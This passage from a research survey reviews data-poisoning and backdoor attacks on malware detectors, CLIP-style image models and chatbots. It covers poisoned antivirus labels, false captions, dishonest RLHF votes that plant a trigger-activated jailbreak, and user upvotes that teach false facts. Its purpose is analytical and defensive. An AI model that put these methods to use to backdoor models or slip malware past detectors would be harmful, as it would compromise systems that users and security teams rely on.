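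Gao and colleagues also studied attacks on a single input in 2021, focusing, according to Blum and colleagues, on how learnability depends on the number of training examples the attacker can change. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and their co-authors showed that replacing roughly √m of m training examples with other correctly labelled ones can make a failure on a chosen input almost certain, if that failure already had a non-negligible chance of happening. For a million examples, √m is 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. The composition of a random training set varies by about this much anyway, so the attacker only has to turn an ordinary sample into one that could have caused the failure by chance.

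All these results assume that some rule in the class labels every example correctly. Blum and colleagues leave out the case where no rule in the class does, because it is unclear what a "clean" label would then mean.

### What trusted labels buy a defender

Trusted labels rule out the attacks that are easiest to carry out. An attacker can't add the target with a false label, and FLIP can't work because it relies on changing labels. Backdoors remain possible but require more poisoned images. *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) reports that a mislabelled backdoor usually needs under 1 per cent of the training set to reach almost 100 per cent success. In Turner and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, 75 mislabelled images were enough, while their correctly labelled version with a faint trigger needed about 300.

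Unlike simple backdoors with false labels, the effective clean-label attacks on images depend on a surrogate model that imitates the victim's. The attacker's need for information about the victim's model probably matters more than the need for extra images. Trusted labels therefore protect best when that model is hard to imitate. A developer who freezes a popular public network and trains only the last layer loses much of this protection, because the attacker can download the same network.

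A defender can get part of the benefit without checking every label. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted examples and used it to rank 50,000 others by how well they fitted their labels. Of these, 100 were mislabelled backdoor images. About 20 of them were among the 300 worst-fitting images, whereas a random sample of that size would contain fewer than one on average. The same check would be less useful against label flips between similar classes, such as dogs whose features resemble those of cats. A person can usually tell these apart, so a defender who can check only some labels by hand might start with the classes that software confuses most.

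## When labels come from software, web text or users

Correct labels protect a system only if someone reliable assigns them, and many deployed systems have no such person. Developers of malware detectors take their labels from antivirus software. Image models learn from captions that strangers wrote on the web, and chatbots learn from people's votes on their answers. An attacker can add a false label to such a dataset without breaking into it, by submitting an input that the labelling software gets wrong, or by writing the caption or casting the vote themselves.

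### Antivirus verdicts

A malware detector needs labels for hundreds of thousands of files, far more than analysts can inspect. Developers often get both files and labels from VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file and have it scanned by more than 70 antivirus engines. Subscribers get access to the files and the engines' verdicts, and developers commonly label a file malicious if about ten or more engines flag it.

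Antivirus engines rely heavily on signatures, short patterns of bytes known from earlier malware. Machine-learning detectors typically use features of the whole file, such as how often each byte value occurs. Changing 50 bytes in a file of 500,000 can add or remove a signature, but it shifts the frequency of any byte value by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, poisoned malware detectors that learn from antivirus engines' labels. The attacker can get malware past a future detector by submitting altered copies that the engines label benign, or get a harmless program blocked by submitting altered copies that the engines flag. A detector trained on the copies tends to give the unaltered original the same label, because the original and the copies have almost the same features. The attacker has to test files on antivirus engines but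 needs no information about the detector. Attacks that insert triggers into correctly labelled malware usually require the attacker to know or guess which features the detector uses.

The researchers ran 13 antivirus engines on their own computer. They also trained eight detectors, which used six kinds of features, on part of a collection of about 241,000 Windows programs. They targeted 30 malicious and 30 benign programs that the detectors had classified correctly. They added 5 to 100 altered copies of each target to the training data, retrained the detectors and tested them on the originals. The table shows the average share of targets misclassified.

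| Copies per target | Poisoning rate for all 60 targets | Labels from Microsoft Defender alone | Labels from 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.40% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.96% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 1.87% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 3.71% | 97.9% | 92.1% |

Yang and colleagues summarise the last row as 92.08 per cent success at a poisoning rate of 0.06 per cent, but 0.06 per cent is the poisoning rate per target. The poison for all 60 targets made up 3.71 per cent of the training set. The attack doesn't seem to need that much poison, though. In separate tests that each had a single target, either a well-known piece of malware or a component of a commercial antivirus product, 100 copies were enough to fool all eight detectors.

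Accuracy on other files hardly changed, so a routine test would not reveal the attack. None of the six defences tested stopped it. The strongest defence, which removes examples with a suspicious training loss, still left 82.14 per cent of targets misclassified. It deleted 5 per cent of each class, enough to remove all the poison if it had ranked the files correctly. A simpler check would be to look for a hundred near-copies of the same program. The researchers recommend limiting such groups of files, but they did not test that limit.

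#### Real uploads and simulated victims

Yang and colleagues tested only part of the attack on a real service, VirusTotal. When they uploaded 30 altered benign programs, the average number of engines flagging them rose from 0 to 25.9, far above the usual threshold for labelling a program malicious. For 30 altered malicious programs, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so a developer would still have labelled them malicious. The uploads are therefore evidence that an attacker can get benign programs labelled malicious through VirusTotal, but not that an attacker can get malware labelled benign.

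The 13-engine simulation gives weaker evidence than these uploads that attackers can get harmless programs labelled malicious. It labelled a file malicious if any engine flagged it, so an attacker needed only one engine to wrongly flag a harmless program, but needed all 13 to miss malware.

The researchers simulated everything after the upload, so no outside developer collected the files or trained on them. A real developer might remove duplicates, check where files came from or scan them again later, and any of these steps could weaken the attack.

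#### Incriminating Android apps

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) introduces AndroVenom, an attack that makes antivirus engines flag harmless Android apps as malicious. It inserts a small file that the engines recognise as malicious into a part of the app that common feature extractors ignore. The file does nothing when the app runs. VirusTotal flagged all 160 apps altered this way, with an average of 13 of its 62 engines flagging each one. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 apps that the researchers repackaged without the file, which shows that the file caused the verdicts.

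The altered app has exactly the same features as the original but a different label, so the effect is a pure label flip, even though the attacker never touches a label. Yang and colleagues point out that this depends on the detector ignoring part of the app, and that a detector that also reads that part would remove the blind spot. Their own method doesn't need a blind spot.

Lan and colleagues also simulated the effect on detectors trained with about 33,000 apps. For a targeted attack on the TikTok app, they generated variants directly as lists of features, without building the apps. The result depended on how many false alarms the detector's threshold allowed:

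- At a threshold that allowed 1 per cent false alarms, five variants, or 0.015 per cent of the training set, made four of the five detectors misclassify TikTok every time. The fifth did so 80 per cent of the time.
- At a threshold that allowed 0.1 per cent, a support vector machine classified TikTok correctly even with 1,000 variants. A detector based on boosted decision trees resisted five variants but failed every time with 500.

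Lan and colleagues also tried an indiscriminate attack. With 1 per cent poison, the share of malware detected at the stricter threshold fell from 54.9 to 43.3 per cent for a neural network, but by less than four percentage points for the other four detectors. Their claim that 1 per cent is enough to make detectors unusable is therefore too strong for most of the detectors they tested. With 20 per cent poison, the support vector machine's detection rate fell from 60.1 to 23.4 per cent. The need for a larger share of poison fits Kearns and Li's result on indiscriminate attacks.

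A targeted attacker has to outweigh only the clean examples that resemble the target, so the number of copies the attacker needs should depend on how many similar programs the training set contains rather than on its total size. This is a conjecture, because neither team varied the size of the training set in its targeted attacks.

The copies also make some defences less effective. Lan and colleagues tested Deep k-NN, which removes examples whose labels disagree with those of similar examples. With 100 variants of TikTok in the data, each variant's nearest neighbours were mostly other variants with the same false label, so the defence gave almost no protection at the looser threshold.

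#### When the labelling software is sometimes right

These attacks work best if the antivirus engines mislabel every altered file. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) generated tens of thousands of malicious Windows programs modified to evade a detector. They added some of these to a training set, varied the share they mislabelled as benign, and measured how often the retrained detector missed other malware disguised in the same way.

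In the first dataset, the detector missed 26.1 per cent of disguised malware before poisoning. It missed 92.8 per cent when disguised programs made up 0.5 per cent of the training data and were all labelled "benign". But when at most a tenth of the added programs were mislabelled, the detector usually improved, because it learned to recognise the disguises from the correctly labelled ones. It became worse than before once a fifth were mislabelled. In a second, more varied dataset, the detector missed 72.9 per cent before poisoning, and the added programs began to make it worse when about 30 per cent of them were mislabelled.

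An attacker whose files rarely fool the labelling software may therefore help the defender. The exact turning points are less certain, because Košťál and Jureček chose the mislabelled programs at random, whereas real software would mislabel the best-disguised ones, which could affect training differently. The first dataset also contained many similar programs. A detector trained on it found only 27.5 per cent of the malware in the second dataset, so the jump to 92.8 per cent may not carry over to more varied data.

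#### What counts as a correct verdict

An antivirus engine that flags an AndroVenom app is working correctly, because the app contains a known malicious file. The label becomes false when a developer takes the flag to mean that the app does harm, rather than that it contains a malicious pattern. Lan and colleagues therefore say that their attack fits neither of the usual categories. It isn't a label-flip attack because the attacker doesn't assign the label, and it isn't a clean-label attack because the label is wrong.

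It is less clear whether "benign" is the wrong label for an altered malicious program. Yang and colleagues don't require every altered program to keep working, since the victim trains on the files without running them. If an alteration disables the program, "benign" could be the correct label for the copy, even though training on it misleads the detector about the original. Labels can also be uncertain without any attack. *An Analysis of Android Malware* found that antivirus engines disagree about which samples belong to the same malware family.

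### Captions

Models such as CLIP learn to recognise images from captions instead of a fixed list of classes. One network, f, turns an image a into a list of numbers, and another, g, does the same for a caption b. Training raises the dot product f(a) · g(b) when the caption belongs to the image and lowers it when it belongs to another. To classify a new image, the user compares it with texts such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the one with the highest dot product. The captions take the place of labels, and developers collect them from the web without human review.

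In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) paired a target image with captions that named a different class. Three such pairs in a dataset of three million made the model assign the image to the attacker's class, out of 1,000 classes, in 40 per cent of trials. A backdoor attack needed 300 poisoned images, or 0.01 per cent of the dataset, to succeed 50 per cent of the time.

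The captions in a targeted attack have to vary. The model can match an image to a false caption by changing the numbers that represent either one, but only changing the image's numbers makes it misclassify the image. When the same image appears with many different captions, changing the image's numbers is easier than changing every caption's.

Carlini and Terzis contrast their low poisoning rates with the roughly 1 per cent that earlier attacks on image classifiers needed. But the earlier attacks were clean-label, whereas Carlini and Terzis use false captions. Shafahi and colleagues had noted that a single mislabelled copy of the target can be enough in ordinary supervised learning. Much of the difference may therefore come from the lack of review rather than from the way the model learns.

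Their results also don't fit the idea that an attacker needs a fixed number of examples. The targeted attack succeeded in 20 per cent of trials with 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million, and twice as often with 3 among 3 million. However, the two datasets contain different images and captions, and each success rate comes from only 32 models.

A caption can also be partly right. Even one that no attacker has touched may name a small detail, or something that isn't visible. One caption that Carlini and Terzis collected for "basketball" describes a hoop without a net. It is therefore harder to judge whether a caption is correct than to see that the label "deer" is wrong for a picture of a truck.

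Most later research avoids these borderline cases. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a study of a defence, tested several backdoors by adding a trigger to 1,500 out of three million images and replacing their captions with ones for the target class. Only its label-consistent attack left the captions unchanged. According to *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), researchers still usually create false captions by inserting the target class's name into template sentences. A defender with a separate image-and-text model should spot these fairly easily, because the caption names something the picture doesn't show. A detector that catches them might still miss captions that are misleading but plausible.

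### Labels that the model assigns to its own data

In *semi-supervised learning*, the developer labels a few examples and lets the model label the rest. The model's guesses, called pseudo-labels, then serve as training labels. An attacker can supply unlabelled inputs and rely on the model to mislabel them.

Suppose the true rule is again that inputs up to 5 are A and larger ones are B. Only two examples have labels, an A at 1 and a B at 9. A program repeatedly finds the unlabelled input closest to any labelled one and copies that neighbour's label. If 7 is the only unlabelled input, its nearest labelled neighbour is 9, so the program correctly labels it B. An attacker then adds unlabelled inputs at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The program labels 2 as A, then 3, and so on up to 6, because each is only one unit from the last. The input at 7 is then one unit from an A and two from a B, so the program wrongly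 labels it A.

The program gave false labels to the inputs at 6 and 7. The developer's two original labels are correct, so checking them would not reveal the attack. Someone would have to check the pseudo-labels, which would take much of the work that semi-supervised learning is meant to save.

Carlini and Terzis cite an earlier attack by Carlini on semi-supervised learning that needed a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, 1,000 times the rate in their targeted attack on captions. An attacker who can't write the labels may well need to poison more data, but the comparison is rough because the two attacks were on different models and datasets.

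### Votes on a chatbot's answers

Developers often train chatbots on preferences. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and votes for the better one. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the usual model of such votes, in which r(x, y) is a score for answer y to prompt x:

probability of a vote for y over z = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y) − r(x, z))))

If answer y scores one point higher than answer z, this model predicts that people will vote for y 73 per cent of the time and for z 27 per cent, and it treats all of those votes as honest. A single vote for z therefore doesn't reveal an attacker, but a pattern across many votes might. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead treats some of the disagreement as error. In its model, outside influences sometimes flip a person's real preference, more often for some pairs of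 answers than for others. If developers can't tell such errors from real disagreement, they will also struggle to recognise dishonest votes.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the developer trains a reward model to predict annotators' votes on which answer is better, then trains the chatbot to write answers that this model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who puts a trigger in harmful prompts and votes for the more harmful answer. The annotator wants the chatbot to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger is present.

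The reward model was easy to corrupt. A version with 7 billion parameters originally preferred the safer answer in about 73 per cent of pairs with the trigger. After 212 dishonest votes, or 0.5 per cent of the data, that share dropped to 42.5 per cent, while accuracy without the trigger was no lower. But the chatbot's behaviour changed only when about 5 per cent of the votes, or more than 2,000, were dishonest. In the second stage of training, the chatbot writes its own answers, so the attacker can't supply harmful ones. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that a method built to cope with disagreement among honest annotators is less sensitive to a few dishonest ones.

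The required share fell to 3 per cent when the researchers ran the second stage twice, or when the attacker only wanted harmful answers on one topic. They kept the size of the dataset fixed, so the experiment can't show whether the attacker needs a fixed share of the votes or a fixed number of them. They also assumed that nobody checks the votes, that both stages use the same prompts, and that the same annotator writes a prompt and votes on the answers. If a developer gave these two jobs to different people, a lone attacker would no longer control the votes on their own prompts.

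#### Choosing which votes to flip

A newer method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains the chatbot on the votes without a reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which each answer has fixed features. As in the logistic regression example for FLIP, flipping one label changes a training step by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's current parameters. Here that amount is proportional to the difference between the two answers' features. An attacker can therefore choose which votes to flip so that their effects add up to the change they want. In a real language model, the features change during training, so the calculation is only approximate.

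*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence against a limited number of flipped votes. It contrasts flipping votes with adding new ones, citing a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds votes may need a large number of them. Flipping a few well-chosen votes may be more efficient, but the attacker must be able to change votes that other people cast. An outsider or a single annotator would not normally be able to do that, but someone with access to the stored dataset might.

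#### Feedback from ordinary users

Companies can also train on the upvotes and downvotes that users give to a chatbot's answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user can change a model's behaviour for everyone using only prompts and votes. A chatbot's answers vary at random, so the attacker can prompt it until it produces the content they want and then upvote that answer. This gives the attacker some control over what the chatbot writes, which Rando and Tramèr's attacker lacked.

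Hillel and colleagues used the method to teach models invented facts, insecure programming habits and false financial news. These results show that preference training can change what a chatbot treats as true, although it is often seen as a way to adjust tone and manners.

An upvote records only that a user liked an answer, so a vote for a false story is accurate if the user wanted to read that story. A developer who checks whether votes reflect users' real preferences would miss the attack, and would have to check the content of the upvoted answers. The practical danger also depends on how a company filters feedback and how much weight it gives to one account.

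### When the training target is free text

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each word of a document from the words before it. The label is the next word, so it is always correct for that document. By this standard, every poisoned document is clean-label, even one that continues a trigger with gibberish. The distinction between clean-label and other attacks therefore doesn't separate attacks that a reviewer could catch from those a reviewer would miss.

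Someone reading the whole document would probably reject the gibberish from Souly and colleagues' experiment, but might accept a false claim in fluent prose unless they knew the facts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) compared three formats for poisoned text, at 0.1 per cent of the training tokens. One imitated a chat between a user and an assistant, which is easy to filter out. Another marked questions and answers with single letters, and the third had no markers. All three strongly affected the models before post-training, so an attacker can influence a model at this stage without conspicuous markers.

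In fine-tuning, correctness is clearer when the prompt has a definite answer, as in arithmetic or spam filtering, than when it has many good answers, as with a request for a poem. A reviewer who reads one poisoned poem from the attack by Sun and colleagues has no reason to reject it, because a poem may mention any country. The reviewer would have to compare several poems to notice that they all mention the same country.

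## From feature vectors to real files, images and text

An attacker can write a false caption or a poisoned poem directly. When the attacker calculates the poison instead, the result is often a feature vector, and they still have to make a file, photograph or document that produces those numbers. Some attacks lose almost none of their effect in this step, while others lose most of it. The loss depends in large part on how the victim's software turns objects into numbers.

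### The inverse problem

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) analysed this step for evasion attacks in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, using malware as their main example. They write φ for the software that computes features, so a program z has the features x = φ(z). An optimiser finds a change δ for which the detector misclassifies x + δ. The attacker then needs a working program z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ, but φ usually has no inverse, because many programs can share the same features and some combinations of features belong to no program.

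For example, a detector might record how many sections (blocks of code or data) a program file has, how many of them are writable, and the file's size in kilobytes. It flags a program if this score is above 1:

s = 0.5 × sections − 1 × writable sections + 0.01 × size

A malicious program with 5 sections, 2 of them writable, and a size of 300 kB scores 3.5. The optimiser's solution has two more writable sections and is 100 kB smaller, which would lower the score to 0.5. But adding writable sections also raises the total number of sections, and the attacker can't remove 100 kB because the program needs all of its code. The attacker can only add two small writable sections, 8 kB in total. The file then has 7 sections, 4 of them writable, and a size of 308 kB. It scores 2.58, so the detector still flags it.

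Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes *side-effect features*, η:

φ(z′) = x + δ + η

Here the side effects, η, are two extra sections and 108 kB more than the optimiser specified. The same edit can have different side effects in different programs, so the attacker often can't calculate them in advance.

Two theorems relate attacks in feature space to attacks on real objects. If no permitted feature vector fools the detector, no real object can fool it either. If the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value and still produce a realistic object, every attack in feature space has a real counterpart. Images nearly meet this condition because an attacker can change each pixel separately.

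The theorems concern evasion, but the first argument also applies to poisoning, because a learning algorithm uses only a file's features. If a poisoning experiment in feature space finds the best attack, its result is therefore an upper limit on how effective an attack with real files can be.

### What changes when the object is poison

Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions for a realistic evasion attack. A backdoor attacker has to meet them for both the poisoned training examples and the triggered inputs used later, but the conditions are not equally strict for the two.

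- The attacker needs *available transformations*, meaning edits they know how to make. Someone disguising malware often can only add code, because removing it may break the program. A poisoner has more freedom with the training files, since they can pick suitable benign programs or write new ones.
- The object has to *preserve its function*. Triggered malware must still do its work. A poisoned training file need not run at all if the victim only reads its features, as in the attack on antivirus labels in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*. It must run if someone executes it to decide on a label.
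- The object has to be *plausible* to a person who inspects it. Poisoned files also have to look ordinary as a group, which is harder when thousands of them contain the same trigger.
- The change has to be *robust to preprocessing*, such as image compression or the removal of unused code. A backdoor has to survive this both before training and when the model is in use.

Side effects can also weaken a backdoor in a way that doesn't arise in evasion. If the edits affect benign programs differently from malware, the trigger the model learns in training will differ from the one in the malware it later classifies. In a clean-label attack, side effects can change the label a file receives, for instance if inserted code makes an antivirus engine flag a benign file.

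A targeted attack without a trigger avoids half of these conditions, because the attacker leaves the target as it is.

### Backdoors in Windows malware detectors

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), the attacker puts a trigger into benign programs, which keep their correct labels, and later into malware. The researchers used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled training examples and 2,351 features for each Windows program.

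They chose the trigger with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output for one program into contributions from each feature. A negative contribution pushes the verdict towards "benign". The attacker adds up the sizes of each feature's contributions, ignoring their signs, and picks the features with the largest totals. They then choose a value for each feature. One method takes the rarest value in the data. Another takes the value v with the lowest

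1 / c(v) + Σ |contribution of v|

where c(v) is the number of times v occurs and the sum runs over the programs that have it. This favours common values that hardly influence the verdict, so there is little existing evidence for the poison to overcome.

A third method builds the trigger one feature at a time. It picks the feature and value that point most strongly to "benign", discards every program without that value, and repeats the search among the rest. The resulting combination therefore occurs in real benign programs and stands out less.

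#### From 2,351 features to 17

Severi and colleagues then built a tool that writes triggers into actual Windows programs. Most of EMBER's features come from hashing, which assigns items such as text strings to a fixed set of counters in a scrambled way. An attacker can't easily find strings that produce the required counts, so they dropped these features and kept 35. Some of those depend on each other, like the two section counts in the example above, so the tool could set only 17 independently.

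The table shows the share of triggered malware that the detector still caught when 1 per cent of the training set was poisoned, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. LightGBM is a detector based on decision trees.

| Detector | How the attacker chose the values | 16 features of any kind | The 17 editable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Rarest values | 0.2% | 59.4% |
| | Common values with little influence | 0.02% | 55.8% |
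| | Combinations found in benign programs | 0.1% | 83.2% |
| Neural network | Rarest values | 33.5% | 41.0% |
| | Combinations found in benign programs | 11.1% | 84.6% |

The paper describes the loss as slight, which fits only the fourth row. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The table gives 55.8 per cent for an attacker with full access. Elsewhere the paper gives 44.6 per cent for an attacker who could only query the LightGBM model, and calls that attacker slightly weaker than one with full access, which implies a full-access figure below 44.6 per cent. With either figure, an attack that had hidden practically all triggered malware now failed to hide a large part of it. The attacker could make up for this by poisoning 2 per cent of the data.

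The attack was weaker still when the attacker was limited to the editable features, had a fifth of the training data and had to use a surrogate model. It then lowered detection by about 11 percentage points with 1 per cent poison and by about 40 with 4 per cent.

#### Do the edited programs still work?

The researchers tried to insert the LightGBM trigger into 100 benign and 100 malicious programs and ran the results in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer that records what a program does. The insertion tool succeeded on 75 of the benign programs. All 75 still appeared benign, and two commercial antivirus engines did not change their verdicts on them. Most failures occurred because the program was already larger than the file size specified in the trigger.

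Only 47 of the malicious programs still behaved maliciously with the trigger, compared with 93 without it. The attacker can tolerate losses among benign files, because trying about 8,000 would produce 6,000 poisoned ones, or 1 per cent of the training set. Losing about half of the malware matters more, although attackers who write their own malware can design it to work with the trigger.

#### PDFs and Android apps

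For PDFs, Severi and colleagues edited the files and then extracted the features again, so their results include the side effects of editing. With 1.5 per cent poison, a detector caught 21.1 per cent of triggered malicious PDFs. For Android apps, they only added entries to an app's list of permissions and hardware requirements, which takes a one-line edit. With 2 per cent poison, the detector caught 42.9 per cent of triggered malicious apps.

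The Android edit is easy to make but may also be easy to undo. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier evasion attack that used the same technique, because a defender can detect and remove permissions that the app never uses. Doing this before training would remove the trigger from the poisoned apps.

### An objection and a simpler trigger

Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, object that this attack assumes "an adjustable feature space" and is therefore irrelevant to many real cases. The criticism is fair for the results with unrestricted features but too harsh for the attack paper as a whole, which measures the loss with editable features and tests real programs. But Shapira and colleagues also point out that about half of the malware could not carry the trigger and keep working.

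Their own trigger consists of three extra sections, which an attacker can add to almost any Windows program. The attacker adds them to the benign programs whose features most resemble those of one chosen piece of malware, and later adds them to that malware. The researchers attacked 100 pieces of malware from each of 234 families and increased the poison until the detector missed them. This took a lot of poison:

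| Share of attacked malware still detected | Poison needed, LightGBM | Poison needed, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 8.7% | 7.5% |

The abstract describes this as a fall in detection from 99.23 to 0 per cent. The 0 per cent matches the results in the body of the paper, but the 99.23 per cent is the success rate of a defence against a different attack. Before poisoning, the two detectors had accuracies of 97.9 and 95.7 per cent.

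The poisoning rate has to be high because the trigger fits any file. Ordinary programs vary in their number of sections, so the clean data probably contains many counterexamples to this trigger, while a rare combination of values has few. Shapira and colleagues estimate that the attack would need a few million poisoned files to succeed completely. This is consistent with Severi and colleagues' remark that companies train on tens to hundreds of millions of files, since 7.5 per cent of 40 million is 3 million. A trigger can thus be easy to put into one file and still require an unrealistic number of poisoned files.

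The test with real files was small. Shapira and colleagues added the extra sections to several samples of the WannaCry ransomware, and a model trained with 8 per cent poison missed all of them. They argue that these sections don't affect how a program runs, but they don't report running the altered samples. The training data came from EMBER, which contains features rather than files.

### Borrowed code in Android apps

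An attacker who can edit more features loses less effectiveness in moving from feature vectors to real files. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) attacked an Android detector with 10,000 features, most of which record whether an app contains a certain component, such as a permission or a call to a system function. To switch on such a feature, the attacker copies working code that has it from a benign app, a technique Pierazzi and colleagues had developed for evasion. Copying only from benign apps also makes antivirus engines less likely to flag the poisoned apps.

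The researchers' software took 144 hours to collect the code and found suitable pieces for 2,171 features, which is 22 per cent of the total, compared with less than 1 per cent for the tool that edits Windows programs. For each feature in the trigger, the attacker picks the piece with the fewest side effects.

This backdoor protects only one family of malware, on the theory that malware authors have no reason to help their competitors. The optimiser looks for a trigger that works together with traits the attacker's own programs share. With 0.1 per cent poison, or about 100 apps, Yang, Chen and colleagues report these results:

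| Malware family | Success in feature space | Success with borrowed code | Features in the trigger, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 92.5% | 20, 31 |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 79.1% | 18, 6 |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 92.0% | 23, 53 |

The Leadbolt trigger shrank because many of its features had no matching code, and its success rate fell the most. The Tencentprotect trigger more than doubled in size, to 53 features, through side effects. It still worked, but the average benign app has only about 50 features in total, so the poisoned apps might look unusual.

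The published algorithm adds up the side effects of the chosen pieces of code and treats the sum as one trigger for all apps. The same code can have different side effects in different apps, so this sum is only an estimate unless the attacker extracts the features again from each finished app.

### Work on malware since 2025

Many researchers still work only with features. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, use the 17 editable features of the earlier attack on one version of EMBER and 19 on a newer one, but state that they did not modify any programs. They show that the choice of benign programs can matter more than the trigger. On the newer data, with 1 per cent poison, a trigger made of rare values succeeded 15.7 per cent of the time when added to the features of random benign programs, and 99.1 per cent of the time when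 added to those of benign programs that resembled malware. On the older data, the two rates were closer, at 77.7 and 97.9 per cent.

This is probably because, as with Turner and colleagues' bird images, a model learns more about the trigger from examples that are hard to recognise without it. An attacker therefore has to find or make enough benign programs that look suspicious.

*RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes real poisoned files to attack a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes and is regularly updated on newly collected files. The inverse problem almost disappears because the features are the bytes themselves, but the program still has to run. The attacker inserts filler bytes into a benign program where they don't affect how it runs, then scores the result with the current detector. A search program keeps and recombines the fillers that make the program look most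 malicious to the detector. The attacker then puts the trigger in a different part of the file.

The filler starts as random bytes because pieces of real malware might cause an antivirus engine to change the label. Xin and colleagues report that the poisoned programs remained structurally valid, that outside antivirus engines still labeled them benign, and that the method worked much better than the trigger alone, especially at low poisoning rates. The method relies on the detector's numerical scores, so an attacker who sees only the verdicts would have less to guide the search.

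### Images: rounding and resizing

Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but an optimiser can produce a change of 0.4. Saving the image as a file rounds that change away, though larger changes survive. In the earlier example of a faint pattern in dog and parrot images, each number changed by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 7.65 steps out of 255. Rounding makes each change 8 steps, so the pattern's effect on the detector's total rises slightly, from 92 to 96.

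Resizing is a greater threat to fine patterns. Suppose the victim halves the width and height of each picture by averaging blocks of four pixels. What remains depends on how the attacker arranged the plus and minus signs:

- In a random pattern the signs partly cancel. The gap between the two classes falls from about 13 standard deviations to 6.7, which is still easy to learn.
- If all four pixels in each block have the same sign, nothing cancels. The gap stays at 13, because averaging reduces the natural variation between pictures but leaves the pattern intact.
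- If each block has two pluses and two minuses, the pattern disappears completely.

These figures again assume that neighbouring pixels vary independently. Lossy compression probably affects patterns similarly, since formats such as JPEG save space mainly by storing fine detail less precisely. An attacker who expects such processing can choose a coarser pattern, just as Geiping and colleagues prepared their poison for random cropping, but a coarser pattern may be easier to see.

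Preprocessing can also help the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues mention *scaling attacks*, which exploit the way software shrinks images. Some programs keep only every fourth pixel in each direction, so they ignore 15 of every 16 pixels. If the attacker changes only the pixels that are kept, the model trains on a different image, while a person looking at the full picture sees mostly the original. The label may then be wrong for the image the model trains on, even though it matches what the labeller saw. A defender can avoid this by showing labellers the resized image.

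The attacks on Google's AutoML service, a minority of which succeeded, provide some evidence that optimised images can survive real processing.

### Triggers in the physical world

A pattern that software pastes onto an image is identical every time, but a real object used as a trigger has to work in photos taken from different distances and angles and in different light. The advantage of a real object, such as a pair of sunglasses the attacker wears, is that the attacker doesn't need access to the image file.

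*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested physical objects as backdoor triggers for face recognition. No suitable dataset existed, so the researchers chose seven ordinary objects of different sizes and colours and photographed volunteers with and without each one, indoors and outdoors. They assumed that the attacker can obtain photographs of people in the training set wearing the object, and can poison the images of every person in it. A company insider might manage this for a staff entry system, but an outsider would have trouble getting strangers to pose with the object.

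Image editing may remove this obstacle. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes an attack on object detection in which the attacker digitally added traffic cones to the training images, and real cones later activated the backdoor. Another attack used shop-bought T-shirts as triggers. The same overview calls for more research into whether results for triggers made of light carry over to real scenes.

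If the trigger is an everyday object, such as sunglasses that many people wear, the clean data contains counterexamples to the backdoor, and other people set it off by accident. An unusual object avoids both problems but attracts more attention.

Defenders also have a harder search, because any accessory could be the trigger. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, developed a method that suggests likely triggers, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, for a compromised network. Its top five suggestions included the correct trigger 74 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a simple exhaustive search. They demonstrated it on one compromised network, so it is unclear how well it works on others.

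### Text and code

Most poisoning attacks on language models have no inverse problem because the attacker writes the documents directly. The problem does arise when an attacker wants to optimise the wording.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers. An optimiser can find the ideal list, but usually no token matches it. If three tokens had the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the ideal value were 0.7, the closest token would miss by 0.2. In an image, rounding to the nearest permitted value misses by at most 0.002 on the same scale. An attacker working with text therefore has to search through combinations of real tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 tokens, and only a tiny fraction of them are readable.

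The victim's software may also divide the finished text into different tokens from the ones the attacker chose. For example, if the attacker places "un" next to "happy", the software might turn them into the single token "unhappy". This is a side effect in Pierazzi and colleagues' sense, and the attacker can check for it by running the text through the same software.

#### Triggers that nobody has to insert

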